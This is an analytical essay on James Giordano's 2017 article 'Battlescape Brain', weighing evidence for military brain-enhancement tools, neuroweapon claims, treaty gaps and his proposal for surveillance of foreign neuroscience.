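# James Giordano's "Battlescape Brain: Engaging Neuroscience in Defense Operations" (2017)

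## Military interest in brain science before the article, 2008 to 2016

"Battlescape Brain: Engaging Neuroscience in Defense Operations" is a four-page article by the American neuroscientist and neuroethicist James Giordano about the military uses of brain science. Giordano lists drugs, devices and biological agents that could improve or impair people in military service, argues that existing arms treaties do not cover many of them, and calls for closer monitoring of other countries' research. The article appeared in the Winter 2017 issue of *The Journal of the Homeland Defense and Security Information Analysis Center* (HDIAC). The US Department of Defense sponsors HDIAC, which a contractor then ran from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The journal publishes short surveys for defense readers, and the same issue includes pieces on long-lived batteries, food security and drug-resistant bacteria. The article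 is not official policy, and both the journal's masthead and Giordano include disclaimers.

Giordano was then a professor of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University, where he also headed the neuroethics program. Neuroethics is the study of the moral questions that brain research raises. He sat on a neuroethics panel at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and advised the Strategic Multilayer Assessment group of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces. He acknowledged in the article that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, funded part of the work. He was therefore addressing institutions that he advised or that funded him, though this doesn't make his claims wrong.

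Giordano wrote the article in 2016 and HDIAC published it in 2017. The issue is dated Winter 2017, but its copyright line reads 2016, and HDIAC later dated the article to 2016 on a podcast page. Giordano gives October 24, 2016 as the day he consulted his web references, so he was still working on the text that autumn. The director's message at the front of the issue cites a page consulted on January 10, 2017, so HDIAC can't have released the finished issue before then.

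### Dual use and the two treaties

Much of Giordano's argument rests on dual use, meaning that research or products made for civilian purposes, such as medicine, can also serve military ones. Tennison, Moreno and Giordano point out in *Security threats versus aggregated truths* that ethicists also use the phrase for work that someone could use for either good or harm. The two meanings overlap but are not the same, since armies also heal people and civilians can poison them. The ethicists Nicholas Evans and Jonathan Moreno give a clear example of dual use in *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (2016), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the 1980s the US Army explored using a family of drugs that act on the brain's alpha-2 adrenergic receptors to incapacitate people. Doctors prescribe the same drugs, at lower doses, for Tourette's syndrome.

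Dual-use technology has often passed from military to civilian use, as the Internet did. In brain science, however, civilian research was ahead and the military was eager to learn from it, according to Tennison and Moreno (2012) in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*. They put cognitive neuroscience budgets for fiscal year 2011 at about $240 million for DARPA, $55 million for the Army, $34 million for the Navy and $24 million for the Air Force. These sums cover research in general, so they don't measure spending on weapons.

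Two treaties govern biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins as weapons, whatever their origin or method of production. A state may still hold microbes and toxins of kinds and in amounts that it can justify for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes, so vaccine laboratories are legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping or using chemical weapons, and its definition of a toxic chemical includes any that causes even "temporary incapacitation". It permits medical, industrial and research uses, work on protection, and law enforcement, including riot control, but it bans the use of riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical facilities,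 but the biological treaty has no inspectors.

A compound that is lawful in a hospital can therefore be unlawful in an artillery shell, and the law-enforcement clause leaves much open to interpretation. In 2002, Russian special forces pumped a derivative of the anesthetic fentanyl into a Moscow theater to end a hostage siege. Evans and Moreno regard this as the best-known recent use of an incapacitating chemical. They doubt that any such agent can be nonlethal in practice, because nobody controls the dose that a child or an old man inhales.

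### Four expert reports

Giordano supports his case with four reports by expert committees. The earliest came from the National Research Council, through which the US National Academies advise the government. The Defense Intelligence Agency had asked which developments in brain science over the following two decades might have military uses, and how well US intelligence agencies could anticipate them.

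In *Emerging Cognitive Neuroscience and Related Technologies* (2008), a National Research Council committee was more confident about drugs than about lie detection. Its members agreed that there was too little good research to support any single technology for detecting lies from the body or brain, including scanners. They disagreed about whether scanning would help in the near term, and those who did imaging research were mostly the hopeful ones. They wrote that existing drugs could already "modulate and even control some aspects of human psychology", and they expected nanotechnology to carry new ones across the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the bloodstream out of the brain. They thought antidotes would matter too. They also expected brain imaging to produce important findings within two decades, and thought the military would most likely be interested in training and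 sharper thinking.

They found foreign research the hardest to judge. They thought important work outside the United States was only just beginning, which made it "almost impossible" to assess accurately, and that intelligence agencies had few analysts who could tell a real advance from pseudoscience and oversimplified journalism. They recommended hiring and keeping such analysts, centralizing the warning process more, working more closely with universities, and monitoring other countries' progress and investment in computational neuroscience. Giordano's main proposal of 2017 therefore had a precedent in one of his sources, although he cites that source mainly for its doubts and for a warning about where surveillance might lead.

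A year later a second committee, led by the neuroscientist Floyd Bloom, reported to the US Army on what brain science could do for its own soldiers. The National Research Council's *Opportunities in Neuroscience for Future Army Applications* (2009) covers training, decision-making, fatigue, brain injury and the links between soldiers and machines. In the preface, Bloom predicted that applications would grow at a rate unseen since the first personal computers, and said the Army could start tracking the promising ideas at once. The committee made 17 recommendations, and the National Research Council lists collaboration with drug companies to sustain or enhance soldiers' performance among their themes.

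The other two reports are from 2014. In June, a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers reported on the convergence of chemistry and biology, a much wider subject than the brain. Giordano groups this report with the 2008 one, saying that both showed military interest but were "equivocal" about whether anyone could realize the capabilities, or whether hostile groups would. He says the National Academies' *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* "clearly and definitively" established the prospects of brain science in military and security settings.

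That last report had a different job from the one in 2008. DARPA sponsored it, and its subtitle promises a framework for ethical, legal and societal issues. Tennison and colleagues, Giordano among them, summarize its recommendations as a five-step process for government agencies:

1. Screen proposed research at the outset.
2. Review further any proposal that raises ethical, legal or social concerns.
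3. Monitor projects and correct them midcourse.
4. Engage the public.
5. Review the agency's own ethics procedures from time to time.

They add that the committee regarded military and security uses of brain science as a significant and growing concern.

This sequence only loosely supports Giordano's account of doubt in 2008 turning into confidence by 2014. The doubt in 2008 was real, but it concerned lie detection and judgments about foreign laboratories, and there was already considerable confidence about drugs. Bloom's committee was optimistic in 2009, at least about helping one's own troops. Giordano's reference list also gives the same year for the "equivocal" OPCW report and the "definitive" American one, so the contrast between them can hardly reflect years of laboratory progress. A committee that designs an ethics review has reason to take the research seriously, but designing the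 review does not test whether a weapon works.

In *Weaponizing the brain*, a later magazine piece, Giordano writes that the 2008 committee found brain science "not yet wholly viable for operational use" and that the 2014 committee moved past that position. This is a fair summary of the first committee's view of lie detection, but not of its view of drugs.

### Giordano's earlier work

Giordano had been making versions of this case for years before 2017. In 2010 he published a short article with Chris Forsythe of Sandia National Laboratories and the neuroscientist James Olds. Its subtitle urged "preparedness and an ethics of responsible action". In *On the need for neurotechnology in the national intelligence and defense agenda* (2011), Forsythe and Giordano called a commitment to brain science "critical to national security". They saw no shortage of science, but thought people lacked an understanding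 of how to turn it to useful and "ethically sound" ends. They wanted more attention to the steps between theory and application.

Weapons became a main subject of Giordano's work with Rachel Wurzman, then a doctoral student. Their 2011 overview of "neurotechnologies as weapons" appeared in *Synesis*, the journal of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research institute in Arlington, Virginia, where Giordano was a vice president. They argued that technologies people usually think of as medical could also serve as "neuroweapons", which are drugs, toxins, microbes or devices that act on an opponent's nervous system. The institute advertised the paper as "provocative", and Science News covered it, describing a pill that makes prisoners talk, toxins that shut down the brain within minutes, and soldiers whose brain chips help them lock on to an enemy. Giordano and Wurzman concluded that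 the United States must be proactive in such research. There was reason for caution about at least the talking pill, since Tennison and Moreno, writing a few months later, quoted a description of the drugged detainee who yields good intelligence as an "urban myth".

In 2014 Giordano published an edited book of 18 chapters, *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense* (the copyright page has 2015). In a chapter written with Wurzman, he proposed "NEURINT", short for neural intelligence, as a new discipline that would use brain science to help collect and analyze intelligence. The name follows the pattern of older ones such as SIGINT, for intercepted signals. The chapter sorted the neuroweapons of combat into drugs, microbes and toxins, and the 2017 article includes all three along with devices. The article also contains nearly the same sentence as the book's cover text, which states that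 the use of such technology is not a question of "if".

"The neuroweapons threat", a four-page paper in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, followed in 2016. Giordano cites it twice in the running text of the 2017 article, once to support his catalog of neuroweapons and once for the claim that drugs, toxins and devices developed as medical products may escape the treaties. The call for surveillance rests more on that second claim than on any other, and Giordano had made it in the Bulletin only months before he repeated it for HDIAC's readers.

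Reuse of this kind is ordinary in a short survey, but it affects how strongly the references support the article. Giordano wrote or edited nine of the 26 works he lists in the HDIAC article. Two more are chapters by other people in his book, and another two are reports from the Joint Staff group he advised.

### Whether neuroscientists should take part

Some of Giordano's colleagues wanted no part in such work. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Socially Responsible Science* describes a pledge that Curtis Bell, an emeritus senior scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, asked neuroscientists to sign. Signers promise to learn about applications of their field that "violate basic human rights or international law" and to "refuse to knowingly participate" in developing them. The pledge does not rule out all military funding, so a signer could still treat brain-injured soldiers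 on a Pentagon grant. Tennison and Moreno quote the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who went further. He supposed that most rational people would prefer a world where nobody did military neuroscience, but that some in the Pentagon found it "too delicious to ignore".

The critics pointed to the 1950s and 1960s, when the Central Intelligence Agency and the US Army ran experiments with LSD, partly out of fear that an enemy might use it as a truth serum on a kidnapped nuclear scientist. Soldiers also can't easily give free consent, because US military law requires them to accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty. The rules for experimental treatments are less clear, and the government has tended to defer to commanders. Evans and Moreno added that a third of the 2016 funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the White House's large research program, went through DARPA. In their reading of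 the past, security priorities take precedence whenever science and security mix. They wanted governments to disclose their brain science programs and stop housing them in defense organizations.

In the paper they wrote together, Giordano, Tennison and Moreno accepted that the conflict between military secrecy and scientific openness has led to unethical experiments on people and to the use of technologies before anyone had shown them to be safe. Giordano still argued for taking part. He believed that armed forces will use brain science whatever its practitioners prefer, so people who understand the tools should advise those who write the rules. He also feared that limits on research in the United States and like-minded countries would create an opportunity for states and groups that ignored such limits.

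Moreno took a position in between. He had served on several National Academies committees that security agencies paid for, and in 2012 he and Tennison argued that cutting ties would only push the same research out of public view. Their model was the nuclear scientists who campaigned against the weapons and helped bring about the test-ban treaties of the 1960s. In 2016 he and Evans argued for moving the programs out of the defense agencies. The two positions are compatible because scientists can talk to the military, and try to shape what it does, without working in its laboratories.

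To his credit, Giordano included chapters by his opponents Bell and Jonathan Marks in the 2014 book. Marks, a bioethicist, had urged skepticism about the security uses of brain science in 2010, in the same journal issue as Giordano's call for preparedness. Dual use weakens Bell's pledge, because a neuroscientist who studies dementia and publishes the results may help a weapons program without knowingly joining one. Giordano's argument about rivals needed evidence of what other countries were doing, but the committee that had looked hardest for it reported in 2008 that nobody could yet make an accurate assessment.

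## The tools the article lists and the evidence for them

Giordano names three ways armed forces were already using brain science in 2016. They used it to diagnose and treat medical conditions, to link people and machines in networks that improve the performance of soldiers and intelligence staff, and to develop lethal and non-lethal weapons. He thinks the second and third uses cause most of the concern, and he lists tools that improve performance in Table I and tools that harm an opponent in Table II. The searchable text of the issue omits both tables, so this report uses the classes Giordano names in his prose.

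The article gives medical use a single line, although it is the most settled of the three. The US military has long tested its members' thinking with a computerized test battery called ANAM, and Giordano (2026), in *Beyond Cognitive Screening*, welcomed the Pentagon's decision to replace it with a newer monitoring system. The 2017 article discusses brain assessment mainly as a diagnostic tool. The formula "assess, access, affect", which joins measuring a brain to influencing it, comes from related work. DiEuliis (2018), a biologist at the National Defense University, put it on a slide about weapons for a talk to the Joint Staff group that Giordano advised. A shorter version, "assess and affect", appears in Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)*.

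Giordano supports his claims about performance with four references. Three are chapters in the book he edited in 2014, and he co-wrote the fourth. Judging by their titles, none of the 26 works he lists is a controlled trial, so the evidence for Table I has to come from other sources.

### Stimulants, modafinil and racetams

The drugs in Table I are stimulants such as amphetamine derivatives, wakefulness drugs such as modafinil, and "nootropics" such as the racetams. Stimulants raise the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder, does this by slowing neurons' reabsorption of both. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a review, cites research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous work such as mathematical exercises. Part of the benefit may therefore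 be increased motivation, which could still be useful to a sentry.

Drugs are the tools in Table I that armed forces have certainly used. In *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front*, Kamieński (2026) writes that US forces have used amphetamines since the Second World War and that some aircrews can still get "go-pills" against fatigue. Modafinil replaced dextroamphetamine as the drug for this in 2017.

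Modafinil also slows the reabsorption of dopamine. The evidence for it is strongest in people who have not slept. According to the review *Sleep deprivation*, one experiment found that it significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake, and another found that it improved sleep-deprived pilots' judgment of risk. But repeated doses may fail to stop the decline when sleep loss continues, and can leave people overconfident about how well they are thinking, which is a problem for pilots because they often decide whether to keep flying.

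There is less evidence that modafinil helps rested people. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"*, a report on British students, mentions only "a small number of studies" that show better thinking on modafinil, with larger gains in the sleep-deprived. The US Army and Air Force have also studied the drug. CNAS (2018), a Washington research institute, described the military's research on enhancement as generally small and found no comprehensive program. Modafinil can help a tired soldier recover some lost performance, but that falls short of producing the "optimized" operator in Giordano's article.

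Of the tools the article lists, racetams have the weakest evidence. Giordano offers none that a racetam improves the performance of a healthy soldier, and how these drugs work is uncertain. Calling them "nootropics" doesn't explain much, because people use that word for very different substances. The search terms for the review *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, for example, include piracetam (the best-known racetam), amphetamines, caffeine, ginkgo and ginseng.

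### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Neuromodulation means changing the activity of neurons from outside, and two methods in Table I do this through the skull. In electrical stimulation, a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp or skin and makes the neurons beneath either more or less likely to fire. Magnetic stimulation is stronger, and its pulses can make neurons in the outer layer of the brain fire. Armies have reason to be interested because failures of thinking account for an estimated 80 to 85 percent of accidents in military training and operations, according to van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues (2025) in *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*.

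Several of these researchers work for the Australian, British and American defense establishments, so they had little reason to play down the technique. An earlier review covered 34 articles from 2008 to 2018, and 26 of them reported some benefit from direct current. The newer one covers 11 experiments from 2019 to 2024 that used military personnel or military tasks, and its results are much less encouraging. Of the nine that applied current through the scalp, five found no effect on behavior or did not report behavior, two had mixed results, and two found a benefit. One of the two that found a benefit had eight people in each group, and the other had 12 Iranian aviators and a high risk of bias.

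The larger trials had weaker results. Direct current stimulation did not help 98 Australian soldiers detect threats (the review's text gives 74, but the three groups in its table add up to 98), and it did not help 74 American participants, some military and some civilian, in visual search. Van der Groen and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the effect shrinks as samples grow. They also found no reliable benefit for vigilance, although an expert panel had ranked attention and vigilance first among the mental functions that soldiers need. Stimulating the vagus nerve through the neck produced one of the better results. Among 40 active-duty Air Force personnel, those who received real stimulation did better at multitasking and on one of two vigilance tests, and felt less tired.

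Nadler, Taylor and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance*. They think tDCS could help people who must switch between tasks or do two at once, particularly when demands are high or unpredictable, but they too report that results vary. Tad Brunyé of the US Army's Soldier Center co-wrote both reviews, so the difference is probably one of emphasis and topic.

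A trial at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory suggests that stimulating the brain with electric current may have drawbacks as well as benefits. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, gave 27 active-duty soldiers real current in each of two directions and a sham treatment, without telling them or the experimenters which was which. Men reacted faster on a test of sustained attention, and women distinguished targets better. Both sexes did better on a test of executive function (the control of one's own thinking). But one direction of current made working memory worse, and the other increased risk-taking.

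The increase in risk-taking was the largest effect Duffy and colleagues reported. It accounted for about a third of the relevant variation in scores, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the improvements. Both results call for caution because the study tested many outcomes without predicting which would change. The improvements appeared on one measure in men and a different one in women, and could easily be due to chance. Risk-taking was measured with a one-minute task of five choices between a hypothetical sum of money now and a larger one later, which is quite different from risk in combat.

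Larger pools of civilian evidence give a clearer estimate. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 randomized trials in which healthy adults trained on mental tasks while receiving either real or sham current. The advantage of real current was 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32), which means the average person in the stimulated group would outscore about 58 percent of the sham group. The benefit was significant on practiced tasks. It was smaller on unpracticed tasks and could have been zero, though the difference between the two results was not significant. An army would want the benefit to carry over to unpracticed tasks, because soldiers' work differs from the laboratory exercises.

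Magnetic stimulation has better results, but for a narrower range of abilities. In *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network*, Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies with 1,009 people, both healthy volunteers and patients. In each study the magnet targeted brain areas connected to the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. Memory for events improved by 0.44 standard deviations. The effect on attention, working memory, language and other functions was 0.04, which is not statistically different from zero. Stimulation worked when it came before people learned the material but hardly at all when it came between learning and the test. This is good evidence that this kind of stimulation can improve memory for events but does not improve mental abilities in general.

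Armed forces had not adopted brain stimulation by early 2026. Kamieński, who wants the United States and its allies to speed up the research, acknowledges that decades of experiments have not led to battlefield use. He thinks the benefits are clearest for novices, which would make training a better first use than combat. He also says that Navy units, including SEAL Team Six, tested a commercial stimulation headset called Halo Sport and saw better marksmanship. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, describe the first reports of its benefits for thinking as anecdotal. When Giordano wrote "at present" in 2016, the phrase was accurate for research and for pills, but not for stimulation as ordinary military equipment.

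### Neurofeedback and brain-computer interfaces

In EEG neurofeedback, electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's electrical rhythms, and the person sees them on a screen or hears them as sound and tries to change them. Companies already sell headbands that do this to improve focus or reduce stress. Kamieński says researchers should compare stimulation with alternatives, including neurofeedback, before armed forces choose between them. Giordano lists neurofeedback in Table I without such a comparison or any figure for its effect.

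Brain-computer interfaces turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, and some also send signals back into the brain. Giordano groups these devices with stimulation and neurofeedback under "brain-machine interfaces". *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes sensing the brain, stimulating it and connecting it to a machine. This division is more useful for judging evidence, because success at one doesn't establish success at another, and a headset that reads brain waves well may not improve them.

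The engineering problem is getting a good signal. Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but the skull and skin weaken the signals they record. Electrodes implanted in the brain record much more clearly but carry the risks of an operation. The best-known achievements have come from paralyzed patients, for whom those risks can be worth taking. Moreno and colleagues describe Matt Nagle, who learned to move a computer cursor with an implant after a spinal cord injury, and Cathy Hutchinson, a stroke patient who used a prosthetic arm to drink coffee. Cables connected both of them to the computers that decoded their signals. The same research program, BrainGate, announced a wireless version in 2021.

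These interfaces restored lost abilities, but a healthy soldier can already move a cursor and pick up a cup, so an implant would have to outperform a hand on a joystick by enough to justify brain surgery. DARPA has had a program for nonsurgical interfaces, and its biological office has described the eventual aim as people and AI sharing control of a task. Experimenters have reported better attention and memory in healthy volunteers with some interfaces. In 2025, however, Mantellassi and Madziwa still placed military use in the "near future" and considered the technology too early in its military development to assess its risks in detail.

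### Weapons and the "non-lethal" label

Table II lists drugs, toxins, microbes and devices, which Giordano called "drugs, bugs, toxins, and bytes" in an email to Gizmodo. The drugs impair the body or the mind, or change emotions so that people become less willing or able to fight. Some of the toxins paralyze muscles and can kill. The microbes, some of which are genetically modified, cause illness of varying severity or death. The devices alter the senses, perception, thought or movement.

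The evidence is much stronger for poisons and germs than for devices. Poisons and germs are already known to disable people, which is why two treaties restrict them. Giordano gives no example of anyone using a device against an opponent. The stimulation experiments don't show what a device could do to an unwilling person at a distance, because their subjects were volunteers who wore electrodes, typically for 20 or 30 minutes. Duffy and colleagues' finding that stimulation worsened working memory also came from cooperative volunteers.

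Giordano also divides weapons into lethal and non-lethal ones without giving a criterion. The 2002 Moscow theater siege, which he doesn't mention, is the obvious test of that distinction for drugs. Russian forces pumped a fentanyl derivative into the building, intending it to be non-lethal, and about 130 of the more than 800 hostages died, nearly all of them from the drug. One siege can't show how every drug would perform, but this one supports Evans and Moreno's doubts about the label. Anyone who calls a new drug non-lethal should have to show that it is non-lethal outside a hospital.

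### A broad definition and a "ripple effect"

Giordano uses Merriam-Webster's definition of a weapon, "a means of contending against another...to injure, defeat, or destroy", and says the question is "not if, but to what extent" the brain sciences will serve such ends. He could hardly be wrong, because the definition is broad enough to cover lawsuits and election posters. It would also cover modafinil for one's own pilots, though Giordano puts that drug in the table of enhancements.

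DiEuliis's slides show how broadly "neuroweapon" can be defined. She lists economic leverage, intelligence and psychological operations as "soft" weapons, alongside "hard" ones such as chemicals and microbes. It can make sense to consider these together, since a government may combine them against the same rival. But such a broad definition removes most of the content from Giordano's forecast that states will use neuroweapons. The forecast could fail if a neuroweapon has to act on an opponent's nervous system, but if the term covers any use of brain science in a rivalry, the forecast came true when an air force first gave its pilots amphetamines, long before 2017.

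Giordano's more interesting claim is that the value of such weapons lies in "amplified disruption", from the individual to the political level, and that readers shouldn't judge them by mass destruction. He thinks this is especially true when a weaker side fights a stronger one or when military and other means are combined. A small initial harm would spread in a growing "ripple effect". Presumably a few unexplained illnesses could frighten many more people than they hurt and push a government into costly or foolish reactions, although Giordano doesn't spell out the steps.

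The idea is plausible. The next article in the same issue of the HDIAC journal, on food security, describes a similar case. In 2016 a disgruntled employee put sand and soil into chicken products at a company in Minnesota, which then had to recall 27 tons of chicken. This sabotage had nothing to do with the brain, which suggests that almost any small act of sabotage can cause disruption that spreads. A neuroweapon would therefore need some advantage over ordinary sabotage, such as being harder to detect or trace.

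DiEuliis did claim that advantage a year later, in a slide describing a "Weapon of Mass DISRUPTION" that would be highly effective, could be covert, and might leave nobody to blame. The slide has no case or measurement either, and Giordano wrote or co-wrote all three works it cites. Neither Giordano nor DiEuliis tries to test the claim, which would require comparing the number of people an attack injured with the number who changed their behavior because of it, then doing the same for an ordinary bomb or poisoning.

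### Influence through markets

Giordano describes a fourth route to power, which needs no weapon in the usual sense. He calls it "strategic latency", the potential to shift the balance of power significantly. He argues that as non-Western countries do more brain research and make more of its products, they could manipulate health care and biotechnology markets to affect other countries' economies and their relations with one another. He takes the idea from a 2016 report by an expert panel at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that helped fund his article. In *Redefining Neuroweapons*, DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano (2020) treat this kind of market power as a "soft" weapon.

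Dependence on a foreign supplier can be a weakness. A hospital that relies on one country's implants needs that country's spare parts and software for as long as its patients live. Yet Giordano names no product, no seller and no country that has given in to pressure from a supplier, and selling more medical devices than one's rivals is also ordinary commercial success. The argument would be stronger with evidence that a supplier had few competitors and a government willing to cut customers off. Kamieński comes closer to a concrete case by naming two Chinese makers of consumer brain devices, BrainUp and PanBrain, and pointing out that Beijing has broad authority to use commercial technology for national security. But he worries that China could put such products to military use, which is a different danger from withholding them from foreign patients.

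## The article's case for surveillance and its test since 2017

Giordano names no country that has used brain science as a weapon or as a means of pressure. His main proposal is closer surveillance to detect such use. He argues that treaties, national rules and scientific journals all fail to reveal important work.

### From treaty gaps to "deep surveillance"

Giordano accepts that the two weapons conventions restrict "defined" microbes that attack the nervous system and "select" chemicals and toxins (HDIAC, 2017). He thinks the conventions might not restrict brain drugs, nerve toxins, bioregulators (natural substances that control processes in the body) and neuromodulation devices when companies develop them as medical products. He adds that such products are easy to buy.

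For drugs and toxins, this gap is narrower than he suggests. Both treaties restrict substances according to their purpose (the "general purpose criterion"), so a drug's medical origin doesn't exempt it. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists therefore argues that "nonlethal neuroweapons" run contrary to both conventions. The main difficulty with drugs is finding out what someone intends to do with them.

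Mantellassi and Madziwa think the treaties are broad enough to cover anything that uses toxicity to affect living processes, but that some brain devices could serve as weapons without being biological or chemical ones. A magnetic pulse isn't toxic, so the gap Giordano describes is real for devices.

Giordano later drew up a longer list with DeFranco and another co-author. They say the conventions do not account for the enhancement of one's own troops, new pathogens made with methods such as gene editing, techniques that change the effect of existing agents, devices used as weapons, or the human being as a "biological agent". They are wrong about new pathogens, which the Biological Weapons Convention already covers. Enhancement is hardly a gap either, since a treaty against biological or chemical weapons has no reason to ban a drug that enhances a pilot's performance. They also object that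 the treaties define weapons vaguely, but broad definitions allow a treaty to cover substances invented after it was written.

Giordano writes that US policies of 2012 and 2014 on "dual-use research of concern" would apply to any such work in federally funded programs. This overstates their reach, because the policies covered only seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. The list included botulinum toxin but not modafinil or magnetic coils. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, a review of policy documents, also finds that the rules for projects funded by the National Institutes of Health do not cover several uses of brain technology outside medicine.

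This matters for Giordano's next argument, which he had made before, that oversight creates an opening for states and groups that don't accept it. The worry is reasonable for dangerous microbes, but the American policies he cites restricted work on stimulators and most drugs so little that they can't have held American researchers back much.

Giordano then explains how military work could stay hidden. Exemptions for health and routine experiments create a "grey zone" in which researchers can study whether something would work as a weapon. Companies can withhold information to protect trade secrets. Individuals can make or buy some of the materials, perhaps with venture capital that a government has encouraged. DeFranco and colleagues add other routes, such as attracting foreign scientists to countries with looser rules or calling a weapons project "defensive".

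Reading the scientific literature helps, Giordano says, but secret and commercial projects may not publish, and scientists hired purely for money may have no need to. He therefore calls for "deep surveillance" of six things:

1. University and industrial programs whose work has security or intelligence uses.
2. The amount and direction of government and private investment.
3. Efforts to recruit researchers with particular knowledge and skills.
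4. The commercialization of products and devices.
5. Military postures, now and in the near future.
6. Market share, now and in the medium term, and the leverage it could bring.

Analysts would use the results in models and war games to plot how brain science might develop, speculate about outcomes and plan for contingencies. Giordano also wants them to consider researchers' tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and can't fully write down. He takes this point from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs. The point is good because a laboratory may have every relevant paper and still fail to repeat the work.

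### An illustration: a stimulator sold for depression

Suppose a company sells a magnetic stimulator for depression, and its country's army secretly wants to know whether a modified version could confuse an enemy. This invented case closely follows Giordano's reasoning. The machine contains no germ or chemical, so the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions don't cover it. Hospital trials are lawful, the company keeps its pulse settings secret, and published papers report only patients' moods.

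Using the first indicator, an analyst might find an army hospital that takes part in the trials, but this would prove little, since soldiers also get depressed. Using the second, the analyst might find a military grant for research on "resilience", which is just as consistent with treatment, while any secret funding would not appear in the public budget.

Recruitment could be more revealing. Treating depression requires a coil held against the head, so an analyst should wonder why the company has hired engineers who specialize in projecting magnetic fields over a distance. Even then, the engineers might be working on another product. Commercialization would provide firmer evidence because an intelligence agency could buy the machine and test it, though the test wouldn't show what an unreleased version can do.

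Military posture would be the best evidence of intent. Infantry units training with the device would strongly suggest a military use rather than treatment for depression. But that sign would come late, and an army with a secret weapon would try to hide the training. Market share would help to show whether foreign hospitals had come to depend on the company, which is relevant to economic pressure but barely relevant to the secret project.

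The six indicators together are better than any one of them, and much better than reading journals, but they are still stronger on capability than on intent. If weapons projects are rare, false alarms are also a problem. For example, if 10 of 1,000 foreign programs aimed at weapons, a method that flagged nine of those 10 and a tenth of the others would give analysts 108 suspects, 99 of them innocent. Giordano doesn't say how to weigh the indicators against one another or how much evidence should count as a warning. A war game based on a false alarm would add detail to the mistake without correcting it.

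The United States would also look suspicious to a Chinese analyst using Giordano's list. Its military pays for university brain research, its army laboratories test brain stimulation on soldiers, and American companies sell brain devices around the world.

### The warning about an arms race

Giordano includes a warning against his own proposal. He reports that the National Research Council's 2008 committee feared that identifying someone's work on such weapons through surveillance might set off a "spiraling reaction" in which others test and produce countermeasures or more effective agents. He expects the same reaction in research on improving soldiers' performance. He was more direct about an arms race than HDIAC later suggested when it wrote on its podcast page that he had "hinted at" one.

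Giordano doesn't answer the warning. He adds that the 2014 report also regarded escalation as a realistic possibility, and that military brain science no longer looks like a "Chicken Little" story of exaggerated fears. If he is right, the danger of an arms race is greater. He suggests no way of limiting it, such as sharing findings with the country concerned, disclosing more about American programs, or requiring strong evidence before anyone starts work on a countermeasure.

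Giordano could have answered that governments that know little about a rival may assume the worst, and that good intelligence can calm them. In 1961, American satellite photographs revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many US officials had feared, and talk of a "missile gap" faded. But surveillance of brain research is less likely to reassure anybody, because analysts can't count intentions as they could count missiles in a photograph. The stimulator in the illustration would look much the same in a peaceful country as in a hostile one.

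Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a similar race, in which states adopt military brain technology and drop ethical and legal limits for fear of falling behind. They cite the view that governments increasingly try to protect their citizens from such weapons by developing their own. They also call the threat from weapons that degrade thinking "speculative and open to debate", so a race could begin over weapons that nobody has.

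### Tightening the treaties instead

Malcolm Dando and Michael Crowley, arms-control scholars at the University of Bradford, have much the same worry as Giordano but put more trust in law. Giordano cites two of Dando's works, one of them to support his claim about treaty gaps, though his main remedy is surveillance. In *Preventing Weaponization of CNS-acting Chemicals*, Crowley and Dando (2025) look for new measures that would prevent the misuse of brain science without limiting its medical benefits. "CNS" stands for the central nervous system, the brain and spinal cord.

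Crowley and Dando call their method "Holistic Arms Control". They first examine the chemicals, the body systems these chemicals affect, and the related dual-use technologies. They then review the law that might apply, including weapons conventions and human rights law, and finally propose improvements. Espona (2026), who reviewed the book for an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons, places Crowley and Dando at the forefront of efforts to explain these agents to policymakers and the public.

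Crowley and Dando worry about governments using such chemicals on their own civilians as well as in war. The surveillance Giordano proposes is aimed at foreign research, so it would miss a domestic police force buying sedative sprays. A clear rule would apply to that police force too. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been unclear on this point because it permits some chemicals for law enforcement. CBW Magazine (2022), reviewing an earlier book by the pair, warns that the international ban could weaken if states keep interpreting the rules for "less lethal" weapons differently.

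A defender of surveillance would probably reply that clearer rules don't stop states from cheating. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret program in breach of it. DeFranco and colleagues argue in a note that nobody can enforce that treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention against a violator without a proper way to verify compliance. The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but an inspector who finds a hospital drug in a hospital can't tell from that whether anyone secretly plans to spray it.

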